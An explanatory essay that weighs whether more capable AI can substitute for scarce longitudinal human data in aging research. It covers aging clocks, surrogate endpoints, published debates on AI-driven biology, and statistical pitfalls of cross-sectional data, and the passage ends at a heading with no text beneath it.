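# Can More Capable AI Make Up for Scarce Long-Term Data on Human Aging?

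## Longitudinal aging data and the work they do

Aging research studies how the human body declines over decades and whether treatments could slow that decline. Its most informative data come from following the same people for years, measuring them repeatedly and recording who falls ill, becomes disabled or dies. These data accumulate no faster than people age. Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence to make up for the missing years of data, while others expect the wait for human results to limit progress however good the software becomes.

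Suppose an AI system proposes a drug that may slow aging in healthy 50-year-olds. Something close to this has already happened in mice. In *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*, Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues (2025) used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to search a public archive of molecular measurements, most of which other scientists had collected for reasons unrelated to aging. The agents made more than 43,000 comparisons between treated and untreated mouse samples. One of the highest-scoring drugs was ouabain, a compound that acts on the heart. The researchers then gave it to old mice and reported that they became frail more slowly and had better heart function and less brain inflammation.

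This is a good reason to wonder about ouabain's effects in people. But a 50-year-old wants to know whether taking a drug for years will delay heart disease, dementia and death, and researchers still have to find that out.

### One person at 50, 60 and 70

Ana, a hypothetical research participant, gives blood at a clinic at 50, 60 and 70 and has a stroke at 73. A laboratory measures the DNA methylation in each sample, a pattern of small chemical tags on DNA that shifts with age. A computer model called an aging clock then estimates her age from the pattern, giving 48, 61 and 74. Other clocks estimate the risk of death or the pace of aging, and some clocks use proteins or routine blood chemistry instead of methylation.

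If the clinic had seen Ana only at 50, and compared her with a different person of 60 and another of 70, it would have had cross-sectional data, in which people of different ages are each measured once. These data are quick to collect, since a single week of appointments can span fifty years of age. But the 70-year-old's measurements don't show what Ana's will be at 70, because that person grew up in a different period and, unlike some people of the same generation, lived to 70. The distortion caused by measuring only those who lived long enough is called survivor selection.

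Ana's three visits and her stroke are longitudinal data, which here means repeated measurements of the same person over time and a record of what later happened to her. Her clock advanced 26 years in 20, or 1.3 years per calendar year. Her reading at 70, four years above her true age, could not have shown this alone, because her clock might have been four years ahead since childhood. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* (Kuo, Moore and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt about cross-sectional studies, which cannot rule out that a person's deviation from calendar age was settled early in life.

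Ana's stroke is an outcome, an event or state that matters in itself, such as death, disability or diagnosed disease. The 23 years between her first visit and her stroke are follow-up, the time during which researchers observe a participant after a study or treatment begins. Follow-up does not require repeated measurement. Ana might have given blood once, at 50, and the researchers might have learned of her stroke from hospital files. For most of its half million volunteers, UK Biobank, a large British health study, has one set of blood measurements and linked records of later hospital stays, cancer diagnoses and causes of death. These data contain real outcomes but no measured change in the blood.

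None of this shows what a drug would have done for Ana. That requires interventional data, which come from people given a treatment in a study, preferably with a comparison group chosen at random. The comparison group matters because Ana cannot both take the drug and not take it. If she starts the drug at 50 and her clock reads 58 at 60, the drug may have lowered her reading by three years, or the reading may have been 58 anyway. The only way to tell is to compare the average reading of many people who took the drug with that of many who didn't.

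A trial that waits for strokes and deaths is slow. To finish sooner, its designers would like to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that takes the place of a later outcome. Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, in *Biomarkers of aging for the identification and evaluation of longevity interventions*, give blood pressure as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a reduction in it as a surrogate for fewer strokes. If the FDA accepted Ana's clock in the same way, a trial might report after a year or two. When Moqri and colleagues wrote in 2023, no biomarker of aging had been accepted as a surrogate, or even given the weaker official grade of "likely" surrogate. Johnson and Sinclair (2026), in *Turning back time*, still class methylation clocks as investigational.

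Several aging clocks predict death better than calendar age alone, but a clock that does so can still mislead in a trial. Herzog, Poganik and colleagues (2025) explain why in their meeting report, *Biomarkers of Aging–NIA Joint Symposium 2024*. The molecules a clock measures may be causes or consequences of bodily decline, and current methods probably pick up a mixture of both. A drug that altered only the consequences could lower Ana's age as measured by the clock without delaying her stroke.

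### Training, choosing and proving

In the example of the proposed drug, data are used to train a model, to help choose a treatment, and to prove that the treatment works. These uses differ in how long people must be observed and in whether the observations can already have been made.

A model learns from examples that pair a measurement with the thing to be predicted. Herzog and colleagues report that biological aging has no gold-standard measurement, so the builders of aging clocks train them on a substitute. The most common substitute is calendar age, which requires only a sample and a birth date. Time until death or the first chronic disease is a more useful target, but years must pass between the sample and the event.

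The DunedinPACE clock condenses two decades of examinations into a single blood test. *Biological Aging Acceleration Due to Environmental Exposures* describes the group it is based on, 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–1973, whose organs researchers examined at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. In *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*, Belsky and colleagues used 19 indicators of organ function to calculate how fast each person was declining. They then fitted a regression that estimates this rate from the methylation in one blood sample. Training such a clock requires following people for years, but the follow-up can already have happened, provided that somebody kept the records or froze the blood.

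Choosing a treatment means ranking candidates and deciding which ones deserve a trial. This can be done without any new years of human follow-up. Ouabain emerged as a candidate from archived mouse data, and cell experiments, genetics and the health records of people who take a drug for some other reason can also inform the ranking. The ranking doesn't have to be very accurate, either. A method that raised the share of good picks from one in fifty to one in ten would be very useful, even though nine picks in ten would still fail. There are already far more candidates than have been tested. Ying and colleagues compared 279 drug treatments that had shifted the age estimates in their mouse data with DrugAge, a database of lifespan experiments. The direction of the effect matched for all five treatments that appeared in the database, which is encouraging, but the other 274 had no entry.

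Proving that a drug works requires outcomes from people who took it and from comparable people who did not. No archive contains this data for a new drug, because nobody has taken it yet, so the years of follow-up have to come after the drug is proposed. A trusted surrogate endpoint would shorten the follow-up, but researchers can trust a surrogate only if earlier trials recorded both it and the outcome.

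Old drugs are a partial exception, because some have completed trials in which the follow-up is over and the outcomes are on file. Herzog and colleagues describe an initiative, FAST (Finding Aging biomarkers by Searching existing Trials), that aims to run molecular tests on stored samples from completed randomized trials of FDA-approved drugs. Its organizers have chosen four candidates: the diabetes drug metformin, two newer families of diabetes drugs (SGLT-2 inhibitors and GLP-1 agonists), and bisphosphonates, which protect bone. If a molecular change is found to produce the benefit of several unrelated drugs, it becomes a candidate surrogate for trials of new drugs.

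### Two meanings of "more capable AI"

"More capable AI" can refer to two different things. One is a specialised model trained directly on biological or health data to make predictions, such as an aging clock. *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research* (Wilczok, 2025) lists about two dozen clocks built with deep neural networks. The earliest, from 2016, predicted calendar age from blood chemistry with an average error of 5.5 years. One from 2024 used methylation and had an average error of 2.8 years. The inputs differ, so the improvement is not entirely due to better AI. Accurately predicting calendar age is also not quite the goal, because even a perfect prediction would give a doctor no more information than the patient's date of birth.

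The other is an AI researcher, a general system that reads, reasons, designs experiments and directs people or laboratory equipment. The agents that picked out ouabain are an early and narrow case. They read the descriptions of old experiments, formed hypotheses, chose statistical tests, searched the literature and wrote reports. Two bioinformaticians reviewed 100 of these analyses and judged 99% of the checkable points correct. That is strong evidence that the agents did the analysis properly, but it doesn't show whether the underlying age estimates have much to do with health. That depends on the clocks, which the agents took as given.

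Scarce data limit the two kinds of AI system differently. A specialised model improves largely through more or better examples, so a shortage of people with repeated measurements limits it directly. An AI researcher has other options. It might notice a freezer of unused samples, design a trial that needs fewer participants, or find a cheap experiment that rules out a drug. Forecasters who rely on "better AI" therefore need to specify which kind they mean, and for which of the three jobs.

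### How scarce the repeated measurements are

Single measurements are plentiful. Ying and colleagues collected 230,516 human methylation samples from the public archive alone. Repeated measurements of the same person are much scarcer. The table compares UK Biobank's blood measurements with two methylation studies, one by Kuo and colleagues in Tuscany and one of older people in Reykjavik (*Changes in DNA methylation–based aging predicts brain damage and dementia*).

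| Measurement | People measured at least once | People with a later measurement | Time between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolites (small molecules in blood), UK Biobank | 500,000 | 20,000 | about 5 years |
| Proteins, UK Biobank, planned | 500,000 | up to 100,000 | up to 15 years |
| Methylation, Reykjavik | 2,602 | 2,081 | about 5 years |
| Methylation, Tuscany | 699 | 699 (323 of them measured three times) | up to 15 years |

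One volunteer in twenty-five has a second metabolite reading, and two readings can't show whether change over time follows a straight line or a curve. The Tuscan study is far smaller but much closer to Ana's case. Its participants gave blood in up to three rounds between 1998 and 2013, and 396 of them died over as much as 24 years of follow-up. Kuo and colleagues call data on longitudinal change in methylation "scant". *Sex-specific nonlinear DNA methylation aging trajectories reveal biomarkers of cancer risk* (2026) describes its cross-sectional design as typical of a field that lacks large longitudinal datasets.

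The protein row describes planned measurements. So far UK Biobank has protein readings for about 54,000 people, and *Plasma proteomic signatures of social isolation and loneliness* reports only 1,290 participants from a sub-study with several visits. UK Biobank has since begun a project to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples, 100,000 of them second samples from the same volunteers. According to UK Biobank's *Upcoming data*, the first release, covering 150,000 participants, is due in 2027. Because the volunteers have already lived through the years between their samples, part of the shortage, at least for proteins, has been due to limited money and laboratory capacity, and it should ease soon.

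Interventional data are even scarcer. In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) gathered 51 human studies that measured methylation before and after a treatment. The studies contain 3,128 samples in total. At two samples per person, that is about 1,560 people, or about 30 per study. They add that nobody yet knows whether short-term changes in epigenetic clocks correspond to later gains in health or lifespan.

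The people in these datasets are also unrepresentative of humanity. Everyone in the Tuscan study had European ancestry. At a 2025 panel, the health entrepreneur Sophie Smith said women of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African origin make up under 1% of clinical trial participants (Oreskovic, 2025, *Longevity science is on the cusp of major breakthroughs thanks to AI*).

### The proposed substitutes

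Researchers have proposed several ways around the shortage. Transfer learning trains a model on plentiful data of one kind and adapts it to a task with little data. For example, a model might train on half a million one-time blood samples before being adapted to a few thousand repeated ones. Foundation models extend this approach. Their developers pretrain one large model on broad data, and others adapt it to many tasks. Simulation computes how a body or a population would change under stated assumptions, which allows researchers to run trials on simulated patients. Synthetic data are records sampled from a model instead of collected from people. Wilczok cites a system that learned from heart scans of people of different ages and then generated images of hearts made to look older or younger. Faster experiments use cells or short-lived animals, or automate the laboratory work. Surrogate endpoints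 shorten human trials by using an early measurement in place of a later outcome, such as a stroke at 73.

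## Arguments about whether intelligence can replace slow data

The case against a quick AI solution to aging has three premises:

1. The outcomes that matter in aging, such as disability and death, take decades to arrive.
2. AI systems can learn only from what somebody has measured.
3. Nobody knows whether a treatment works until people have taken it and researchers have recorded the outcomes.

If all three are true, more intelligence cannot shorten the process by much. People who reject that conclusion dispute different parts of the argument, and some accept a surprising amount of it.

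### What limits a very intelligent system

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output, and the answer depends on what else is scarce. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from extra pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies this reasoning to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is abundant.

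He lists five limits. First, experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, and many have to be done in sequence. Second, data may be lacking. Third, some systems are inherently complex, even chaotic, so small errors grow quickly and a vast increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Fourth, people impose constraints, including the rules for clinical trials. The fifth limit is physical laws. He thinks the main limits in biology are speed, data and complexity, and that human constraints come in later, when trials begin.

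Amodei uses particle physics as his example of a field short of data. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Long-term data on human aging can't be sped up this way, because it takes twenty years to observe twenty years of a person's life. But ingenuity and money can get more information out of years that people have already lived, as UK Biobank is doing with its stored blood.

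Biologists who doubt AI often say that it can analyze data better but can't produce more data or improve their quality. Amodei answers that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind, because he is predicting a "virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, including inventing new ways to measure things. He expects the limits on data to severely restrict such systems at first, but he expects the systems to find ways around them over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

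He argues from the history of biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. Many also came late. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. If the main shortage is good ideas, a large supply of very able researchers might make such discoveries ten times as fast. He is very skeptical, though, that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

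The CRISPR story shows that decades can pass before someone thinks of a use for a discovery. It is a weaker guide to aging treatments, because a scientist can test in a dish, within days or weeks, whether a molecule cuts a gene. The inventor of a drug to prevent strokes in healthy 50-year-olds cannot quickly find out whether it works. Most of the tools on Amodei's list, such as microscopes, genome sequencing and neurons that fire under light, could be tested quickly, like gene editing.

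Another obstacle is that laboratory research requires manual work. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty retells a story from Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse. One of Rodriques's projects kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. To find the problem, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told the AI news site Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. These obstacles are real, but they are unrelated to how slowly humans age, and people can do the manual work until engineers improve the robots.

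### The decades of waiting

Amodei predicts that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan, but he adds in a footnote that we may not know it has happened within the 5 to 10 years he is writing about. He doesn't dispute that aging outcomes take a long time to observe, and he concedes that a treatment may exist long before anyone knows it works.

The better reply is that research doesn't have to wait for outcomes at every step. Suppose developing an aging drug takes k rounds, each with d years of design and T years of follow-up, for a total of k × (d + T) years. Three rounds with five years of design and twenty of follow-up would take 75 years. An AI researcher that cut design to six months per round would only reduce the total to 61.5 years. If it also got the drug right on the first attempt, the total would be 20.5 years. If a trusted surrogate endpoint cut follow-up to two years,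 three rounds with six months of design each would take 7.5 years.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Needing fewer rounds helps a great deal more than thinking faster, which helps little. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of attempts in humans, which he considers especially important for aging drugs. Running many trials in parallel also helps, since a hundred drugs can be tested over the same twenty years. None of this changes T. To shorten it, researchers need either an earlier measurement they can trust or participants old enough for outcomes to come soon.

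### Learning from what nobody has measured

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, calls the shortage of measurements the "data problem". In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that the models that generate text, pictures and music were trained on billions of examples of each, and that training on essays about music would not have been enough to generate music. He argues that a model of the aging body would likewise need direct measurements from people of different ages, sexes, ancestries and medical histories, and that millions of people would have to consent to provide them. Miller guesses that researchers have about 0.01% of the data they need.

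Miller gives no calculation for this figure, and the right one depends on the goal. He has in mind a model accurate in every biochemical detail, but choosing a drug requires much less. Doctors, for example, used aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

One response to the scarcity of long-term data is that plenty of biomedical data already exist but have not been analyzed properly. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, agrees that there are a lot of data but doubts that anyone knows how to clean them up, or even whether it can be done. An essay on biomedical progress from Markov Bio gives a more hopeful view, on the grounds that large neural networks tolerate messy inputs. It also quotes a warning from Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug discovery company Insitro. She says that when researchers pool experiments done under different conditions,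 a model tends to learn the differences between the experiments, because these are stronger than the biological signal. AI may well become good at handling such problems, but it cannot recover measurements that nobody took.

More capable AI could collect new data, however. In the comments under Miller's post, one reader imagined an AI running trillions of "lab-on-a-chip" experiments, which test drugs on living tissue in tiny devices, as well as quick studies of worms and of zebrafish that develop cancer within two to four weeks. Miller answered that the data required to run trillions of such experiments don't exist. The commenter asked why anyone would need data to run an experiment whose purpose is to collect them. Miller replied that all this sounds wildly speculative to people who work in biomedical research. That doesn't answer the question, so the commenter has the stronger argument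 here.

Miller's argument would have been stronger if he had said that a trillion experiments on the wrong thing may teach very little about people. Markov Bio gives a rough estimate of this problem. The prediction error of a large neural network tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data N, so that error is proportional to N^(−a). If the data come from mice and the predictions concern humans, the exponent shrinks from a to a × t, where t lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well mouse data carry over. Ignoring constants, it then takes H^(1/t) mouse data points to match H human ones. Matching a million human data points would take a billion from mice if t = 2/3, and a trillion if t = 1/2.

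The values of t are illustrative, and the essay's author is unsure whether the mathematics applies. But Jack Scannell's study of drug discovery, which the essay cites, reaches a similar conclusion. It found that when good drugs are rare, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 can help as much as running 10 or even 100 times as many tests.

So an AI doing research might gain more from inventing one better stand-in for human tissue than from running the existing ones many more times. Inventing one takes ingenuity, which supports Amodei's argument. But someone would still have to show that the new stand-in is better by comparing its results with what happened to people.

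### Simulating biology from first principles

The same commenter suggested, more boldly, that an AI system could simulate the body from the laws of physics, starting with individual atoms, and so run the equivalent of a decades-long human trial in software. If this worked, it would solve most of the data problem.

Miller is extremely skeptical. Biology spans scales from single molecules to whole bodies, and from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades, and he sees nothing in it comparable to the physical laws that let scientists simulate weather. The commenter replied that a simulation wouldn't need to model every atom, because it could use simplified models at each scale, as weather forecasters do. The commenter added that a superintelligence might have vastly more computing power.

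The commenter is right in principle, since bodies obey physics, but even the simplest cells suggest how far off this is in practice. Biologists have engineered bacteria with almost no genes beyond those they need to grow, partly because such cells should be easier to model. According to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026), the smallest has 438 proteins, and the functions of about 15% of them, or some 65, are unknown. Computational methods have suggested functions for around a quarter of these.

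*Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026) builds on a simulation of a minimal bacterium through one cell cycle, which lasts 105 minutes. Twenty years of human life is about 100,000 times as long, and a human body has about 37 trillion cells. The model cell copies its DNA at 100 letters a second, a speed based on laboratory measurements of a related microbe rather than derived from first principles. Another team, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026), made a simplified molecular model of a minimal cell at about half its usual diameter to keep the computation manageable.

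Computing power may grow enough to close part of this gap, but missing knowledge is the harder problem, because a simulation has to start with the right contents and rates, and those come from measurement. Markov Bio goes further, arguing that even a perfect molecular map of a cell would be a poor tool for controlling it, because using the map would take a lot of computation and it describes the cell at the wrong level. Markov Bio instead proposes training a large network on huge amounts of biological data until it can predict how cells and tissues change, without trying to reproduce the underlying mechanism. This may work very well, but the predictions would still depend on biological measurements, so Miller's objection would apply again. McCarty, who dreams of seeing an accurate virtual cell in his lifetime, thinks it will first take better experiments, since most current methods record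 a cell's molecules at a single moment and miss how they change.

### Testing treatments on people

Miller's other objection is the "feedback problem". Developers of a language model can judge its answers immediately and train it further on human ratings, but researchers testing a longevity treatment may have to wait decades to see its benefits and side effects.

Biologists make rapid progress when they get results quickly. In directed evolution, for example, they repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best versions. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* explains that this approach depends on a clear, measurable sign of progress and doesn't carry over to research whose goal nobody can define that way. Aging has no agreed measure of this kind, and Amodei guesses that the most important thing missing may be a biomarker that drugs can't improve without slowing aging itself.

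Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), responds to an interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, who trained in genomics and now works on making trials faster, thinks this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time its trial takes. About 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed. AI may raise that figure, but recruiting 1,000 patients and waiting for their outcomes would take about as long as before. Osteoporosis drugs, for example, still need trials lasting years, even though researchers can select them with an unusually reliable rat model. Amodei's answer is that drugs with large effects need smaller and quicker trials.

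She also distinguishes between two purposes of trials. Researchers run large, late trials mainly to confirm that a drug works and is safe, and small, early ones mainly to learn what the drug does inside a human body and why it falls short.

*Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses CAR-T therapy as its main example of learning. Doctors take immune cells called T cells from a cancer patient, engineer them to recognize a protein on the cancer cells and put them back. The first versions killed tumor cells well in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, showed why. The engineered cells entered the blood and recognized the cancer, but their numbers soon dwindled. T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the early designs lacked it. In a 2011 first-in-human study, cells with the second signal multiplied more than a thousandfold and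 lasted for months, even though the dose was so low that the researchers had not expected a response.

This is good evidence that laboratory results can mislead and that data from a few patients can correct them. But it could also support Amodei's view. Immunologists had known about the second signal for decades, so a researcher with a perfect command of the literature might have included it from the start. Still, there were several plausible explanations for the failure, and the right one is easy to pick in hindsight. The example is hard to apply to aging because the answer came so quickly. The cells peaked about 28 days after infusion, and the researchers could count them. An early trial in healthy 50-year-olds could show within weeks whether a drug reaches its target and what immediate side effects it has, but not whether it makes a stroke at 73 less likely.

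Teslo infers from all this that the problem is circular. AI will predict trial results with near certainty only after learning from rich human data, but such data come from trials, and "the loop is only as fast as its slowest component". Most current systems for drug development learn from cells and animals instead. This dependence on trials slows progress but doesn't stop it. Completed trials with stored samples, like those the FAST initiative plans to examine, let researchers do one round of learning without waiting for new trials, and small learning trials can run in parallel. Teslo wants many more of these small trials, under lighter rules like Australia's.

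A reader who replied to her at Asimov Press thinks an AI could escape the circle. A system as able as the best scientists would need no more data than they do to design a drug. It might also invent a laboratory system, perhaps using lab-grown organs, that produces results 100 times as fast as trials and predicts with 99% certainty what will happen in people. And if every patient with some chronic disease were healthy by every measure a few months into a trial, hardly anyone would insist on 15 more years of study.

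The point about chronic disease is persuasive, but healthy 50-year-olds have no illness to recover from. The 99% figure is harder to accept because researchers would need a reason to believe it. If they relied only on the system's track record, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, each checked against a human result, to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1% (0.99^300 is about 0.05). A deep understanding of how a drug works could justify confidence with far fewer cases, as it does in engineering. The two sides disagree largely about whether that kind of understanding will ever be possible in biology.

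In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei expects AI simulation or analysis to soon replace many slow and expensive steps in drug testing. He lists modeling how the body handles a drug, predicting toxicity, choosing doses, validating biomarkers, creating synthetic comparison groups and using surrogate endpoints. Most of these would reduce costs or the number of animals or participants needed. Only surrogate endpoints, along with the biomarker validation they rely on, would remove decades of follow-up from a trial in healthy people, and he calls these endpoints particularly important in aging.

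### The comparison with AlphaFold

Optimists often cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out a single shape by experiment could take years, and AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million. It is the best example so far of AI replacing slow biological data, so it matters how closely the problem of predicting aging resembles that of predicting protein shapes.

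In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis (2024) names three features of a problem that suits AI: an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Protein folding, the subject of his prize-winning work, had all three. Biologists had spent decades filling a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with about 170,000 structures. The output was always a set of positions in space. Researchers could check a prediction against a structure found by experiment, and a competition had done this every two years since 1994.

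The search for aging treatments has an enormous number of possible answers but few of the other features on this list. Transformer makes the comparison for cancer, which has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank and where the answer might be anything from a small molecule to a living cell therapy. The same is true of aging, where testing a treatment can take decades.

A less obvious difference is how much the input determines the answer. Hassabis cites the hypothesis that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. If so, its sequence largely determines its shape. Ana's blood at 50 doesn't determine whether she has a stroke at 73, because that also depends on what happens to her in between. A model can use her blood to estimate her risk, but not to establish whether she will have the stroke.

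Optimists can point out that AlphaFold's developers also lacked enough data and generated more. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how they used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on a mixture of these and real structures, which improved accuracy considerably. According to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*, the system's own predictions made up 75% of the mixture. However, the system could reach high accuracy with the real structures alone, and the developers could use other real structures to confirm that the extra training had helped. An aging model trained on its own predictions would need real outcomes for the same check.

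Hassabis also conjectures that learning algorithms can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. Even if he is right, a learning algorithm needs observations in which the pattern appears.

None of this settles the dispute, but the comparison counts heavily against the idea that a specialised model trained on today's data could do for aging drugs what AlphaFold did for proteins. It counts less against Amodei, who treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle from a narrow tool and expects general AI systems to build many more such tools. The data in the Protein Data Bank were also slow to collect, and AI became useful after people had paid to collect them. UK Biobank is the beginning of a similar archive for predicting who will fall ill, but an archive of the effects of aging treatments will have to come from trials.

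### What each side would have to show

Researchers could test Amodei's question about how much extra intelligence helps by giving AI systems of different ability the same data and asking each to predict the results of completed trials. If accuracy keeps rising with ability, existing data contain more information than the skeptics think. If accuracy levels off and rises again only when the systems receive new human measurements, data are the limit. The systems must not have seen the trial results in training, which is hard to guarantee for published results.

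People who think AI can replace slow data would need different evidence for different uses. For choosing treatments, it would be enough if the aging drugs that AI systems select succeeded in human trials clearly more often than one time in ten, with all predictions, including those of failure, recorded beforehand. Using AI to prove that a treatment works would require much stronger evidence. A drug's effect on some early measurement would have to predict its effect on later disability or death. This would have to hold for several drugs that act in different ways, including some that turned out to be useless or harmful, and in trials that weren't used to develop the measurement.

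Aging is slow, but that doesn't by itself prove that nothing faster can substitute for observing it, so the skeptics need evidence too. They would have to show that early measurements keep failing this test even when capable AI systems choose them from rich data, or that drugs that do well in the best laboratory models fail in people as often as other drugs do. No one can check Miller's 0.01% until he says how much data is enough, and for which task. A surrogate that passed for even one class of aging drug would refute the claim that intelligence can never shorten the wait, but the first people to take a new class of drug would have no guarantee that the surrogate worked for it.

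## What single measurements can and cannot reveal about change

UK Biobank has metabolite readings from half a million people, but second readings from only 20,000 of them. A large enough model trained only on the first readings can learn precisely how 60-year-olds differ from 50-year-olds as a group, but no model of any size can learn from them how a particular 50-year-old will change by 60, because quite different patterns of individual change would produce exactly the same first readings.

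### The same averages from different lives

Suppose a blood marker averages 50 in people aged 50 and 60 in people aged 60, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 in both groups. Everyone's marker might rise by exactly 10 over the decade, keeping people in the same rank order. A woman who measures 57 at age 50 would then measure 67 at 60. But people's ranks at 60 could also be completely unrelated to their ranks at 50. Her reading at 50 would then not help predict her reading at 60, and the best guess would be the average, 60. If the readings follow a bell curve, the marker would fall in about 8% of people in this second case, compared with nobody in the first.

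Let r be the correlation between a person's readings at the two ages. The best prediction for someone who starts at y is 60 + r × (y − 50). For someone who starts at 57, that gives 67 when r = 1 and 60 when r = 0. But r has no effect on the average or the spread at either age, so nobody can estimate it from people measured once. A hundred million single measurements would make the estimated averages more precise but leave r unknown. A bigger model wouldn't help, because every value of r fits the data equally well.

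By contrast, if the true value of r is 0.5, measuring 300 people at both ages would let researchers estimate r to within about 0.1. Repeated measurements are scarce, but a simple question like this one doesn't require many.

*Genetics of physiological dysregulation* explains, for biomarkers in general, the ambiguity that made Ana's reading at 70 hard to interpret on its own. The same ambiguity affects aging clocks. A clock trained on calendar age gives the most weight to the markers that follow calendar age most closely, and its builders hope that these markers also show who is biologically older or younger than their years. *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors* (Sluiskes et al., 2024) calls this the identical-association assumption and proves that cross-sectional data cannot test it. For example, a marker that rose at the same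 speed in everybody would track calendar age perfectly without showing who was aging quickly.

### Differences between generations

Suppose a marker rises by 1.0 a year in every person, but people born each year start life 0.3 higher than those born the year before, perhaps because diets have changed. A research team surveys people of all ages in a single year. Someone who is a year older has aged for one more year, which adds 1.0, but was born a year earlier, which subtracts 0.3. In the survey, the marker therefore rises by only 0.7 per year of age.

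In general, the survey's slope equals a − c, where a is the yearly change within people and c is the change in the marker's starting level with each later birth year. A slope of 0.7 would also appear if the marker rose by 0.7 a year and generations were identical, or if the marker never changed with age and each later birth year started 0.7 lower.

Repeating the survey ten years later with new participants would let the team compare people born in the same year at two different ages. They would find a rise of 10 points, or 1.0 a year. But this comparison would also include the effects of anything that changed for everyone in that decade, such as a popular new drug or different laboratory equipment. It would also give only the average change, so r would still be unknown.

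Errors of this kind are common in real data. *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects* (Schoeler, Wiegrebe and colleagues, 2026) compared two estimates of the effect of age on 31 traits in UK Biobank. One came from a single survey of up to 498,845 people, and the other from changes within up to 99,459 people who came back. The two estimates had opposite signs for seven traits. For example, smoking and drinking appeared to increase with age in the survey but declined within individuals. The number of medications people took rose with age in both analyses, but about three times as fast in the survey. Birth-year differences accounted for 90.8% of the variation in the gaps between the two estimates.

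The survey was still useful, since its estimates explained about 71% of the variation in the within-person estimates. The within-person estimates also don't measure only aging, because people in Britain may have smoked less over those years for reasons unrelated to growing older. But the survey was about five times as large as the follow-up group, and its larger size did not correct the wrong signs in its estimates.

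### The people missing from older samples

Survivor selection is harder to notice because the people who died are missing from the data. Suppose a population of 60-year-olds contains equal numbers of fast and slow agers, and 4% of the fast agers and 1% of the slow agers die each year. After twenty years, about 44% of the fast agers (0.96^20) and 82% of the slow agers (0.99^20) are still alive. Fast agers then make up about 35% of the survivors (0.44 / (0.44 + 0.82)).

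This also distorts estimates of how fast people age. If a marker is 60 in everyone at age 60 and then rises by 1.5 a year in fast agers and 0.5 in slow agers, the average rate in the original population is 1.0. By age 80, fast agers reach 90 and slow agers reach 70. Because fewer fast agers survive, the average among survivors is only 77, which makes the apparent rate 0.85. Following the same people over time shows researchers who died and how quickly their markers had been rising.

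The distortion is worse for a scientist looking for the causes of aging. In *Biomarkers for aging identified in cross-sectional studies tend to be non-causative* (2020), Nelson, Promislow and Masel simulated populations in which only some sites in the genome caused aging, so they knew which sites a search should find. They then searched as a cross-sectional study would, by comparing people of different ages at one time. The sites they identified this way were less likely to cause aging than sites picked at random.

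Looking at data can be worse than guessing, as a small example shows. Suppose two sites on the DNA would each be altered in half of all 80-year-olds if nobody died early. An alteration at one site is harmless, while an alteration at the other halves a person's chance of reaching 80. Among the people who do reach 80, half have the harmless alteration but only a third have the harmful one, because more of the people with the harmful one have died. A search that ranks sites by the strength of their association with age will therefore put the harmless site first.

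Nelson and colleagues found that they could correct the bias by adding information from longitudinal studies about which measurements are associated with a higher risk of death. In the example, people with the harmful alteration die sooner than others of the same age, which researchers can see only if someone records the deaths. With this information included, cross-sectional data became effective for identifying causes. A modest amount of longitudinal data can therefore make a large cross-sectional dataset much more useful.

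These results come from simulations. In real data, the size of the bias depends on how strongly the causes of aging affect survival. It should be small in a study of 40-year-olds, because few of their contemporaries have died, and large in a study of 90-year-olds.

### Assuming that people keep their rank

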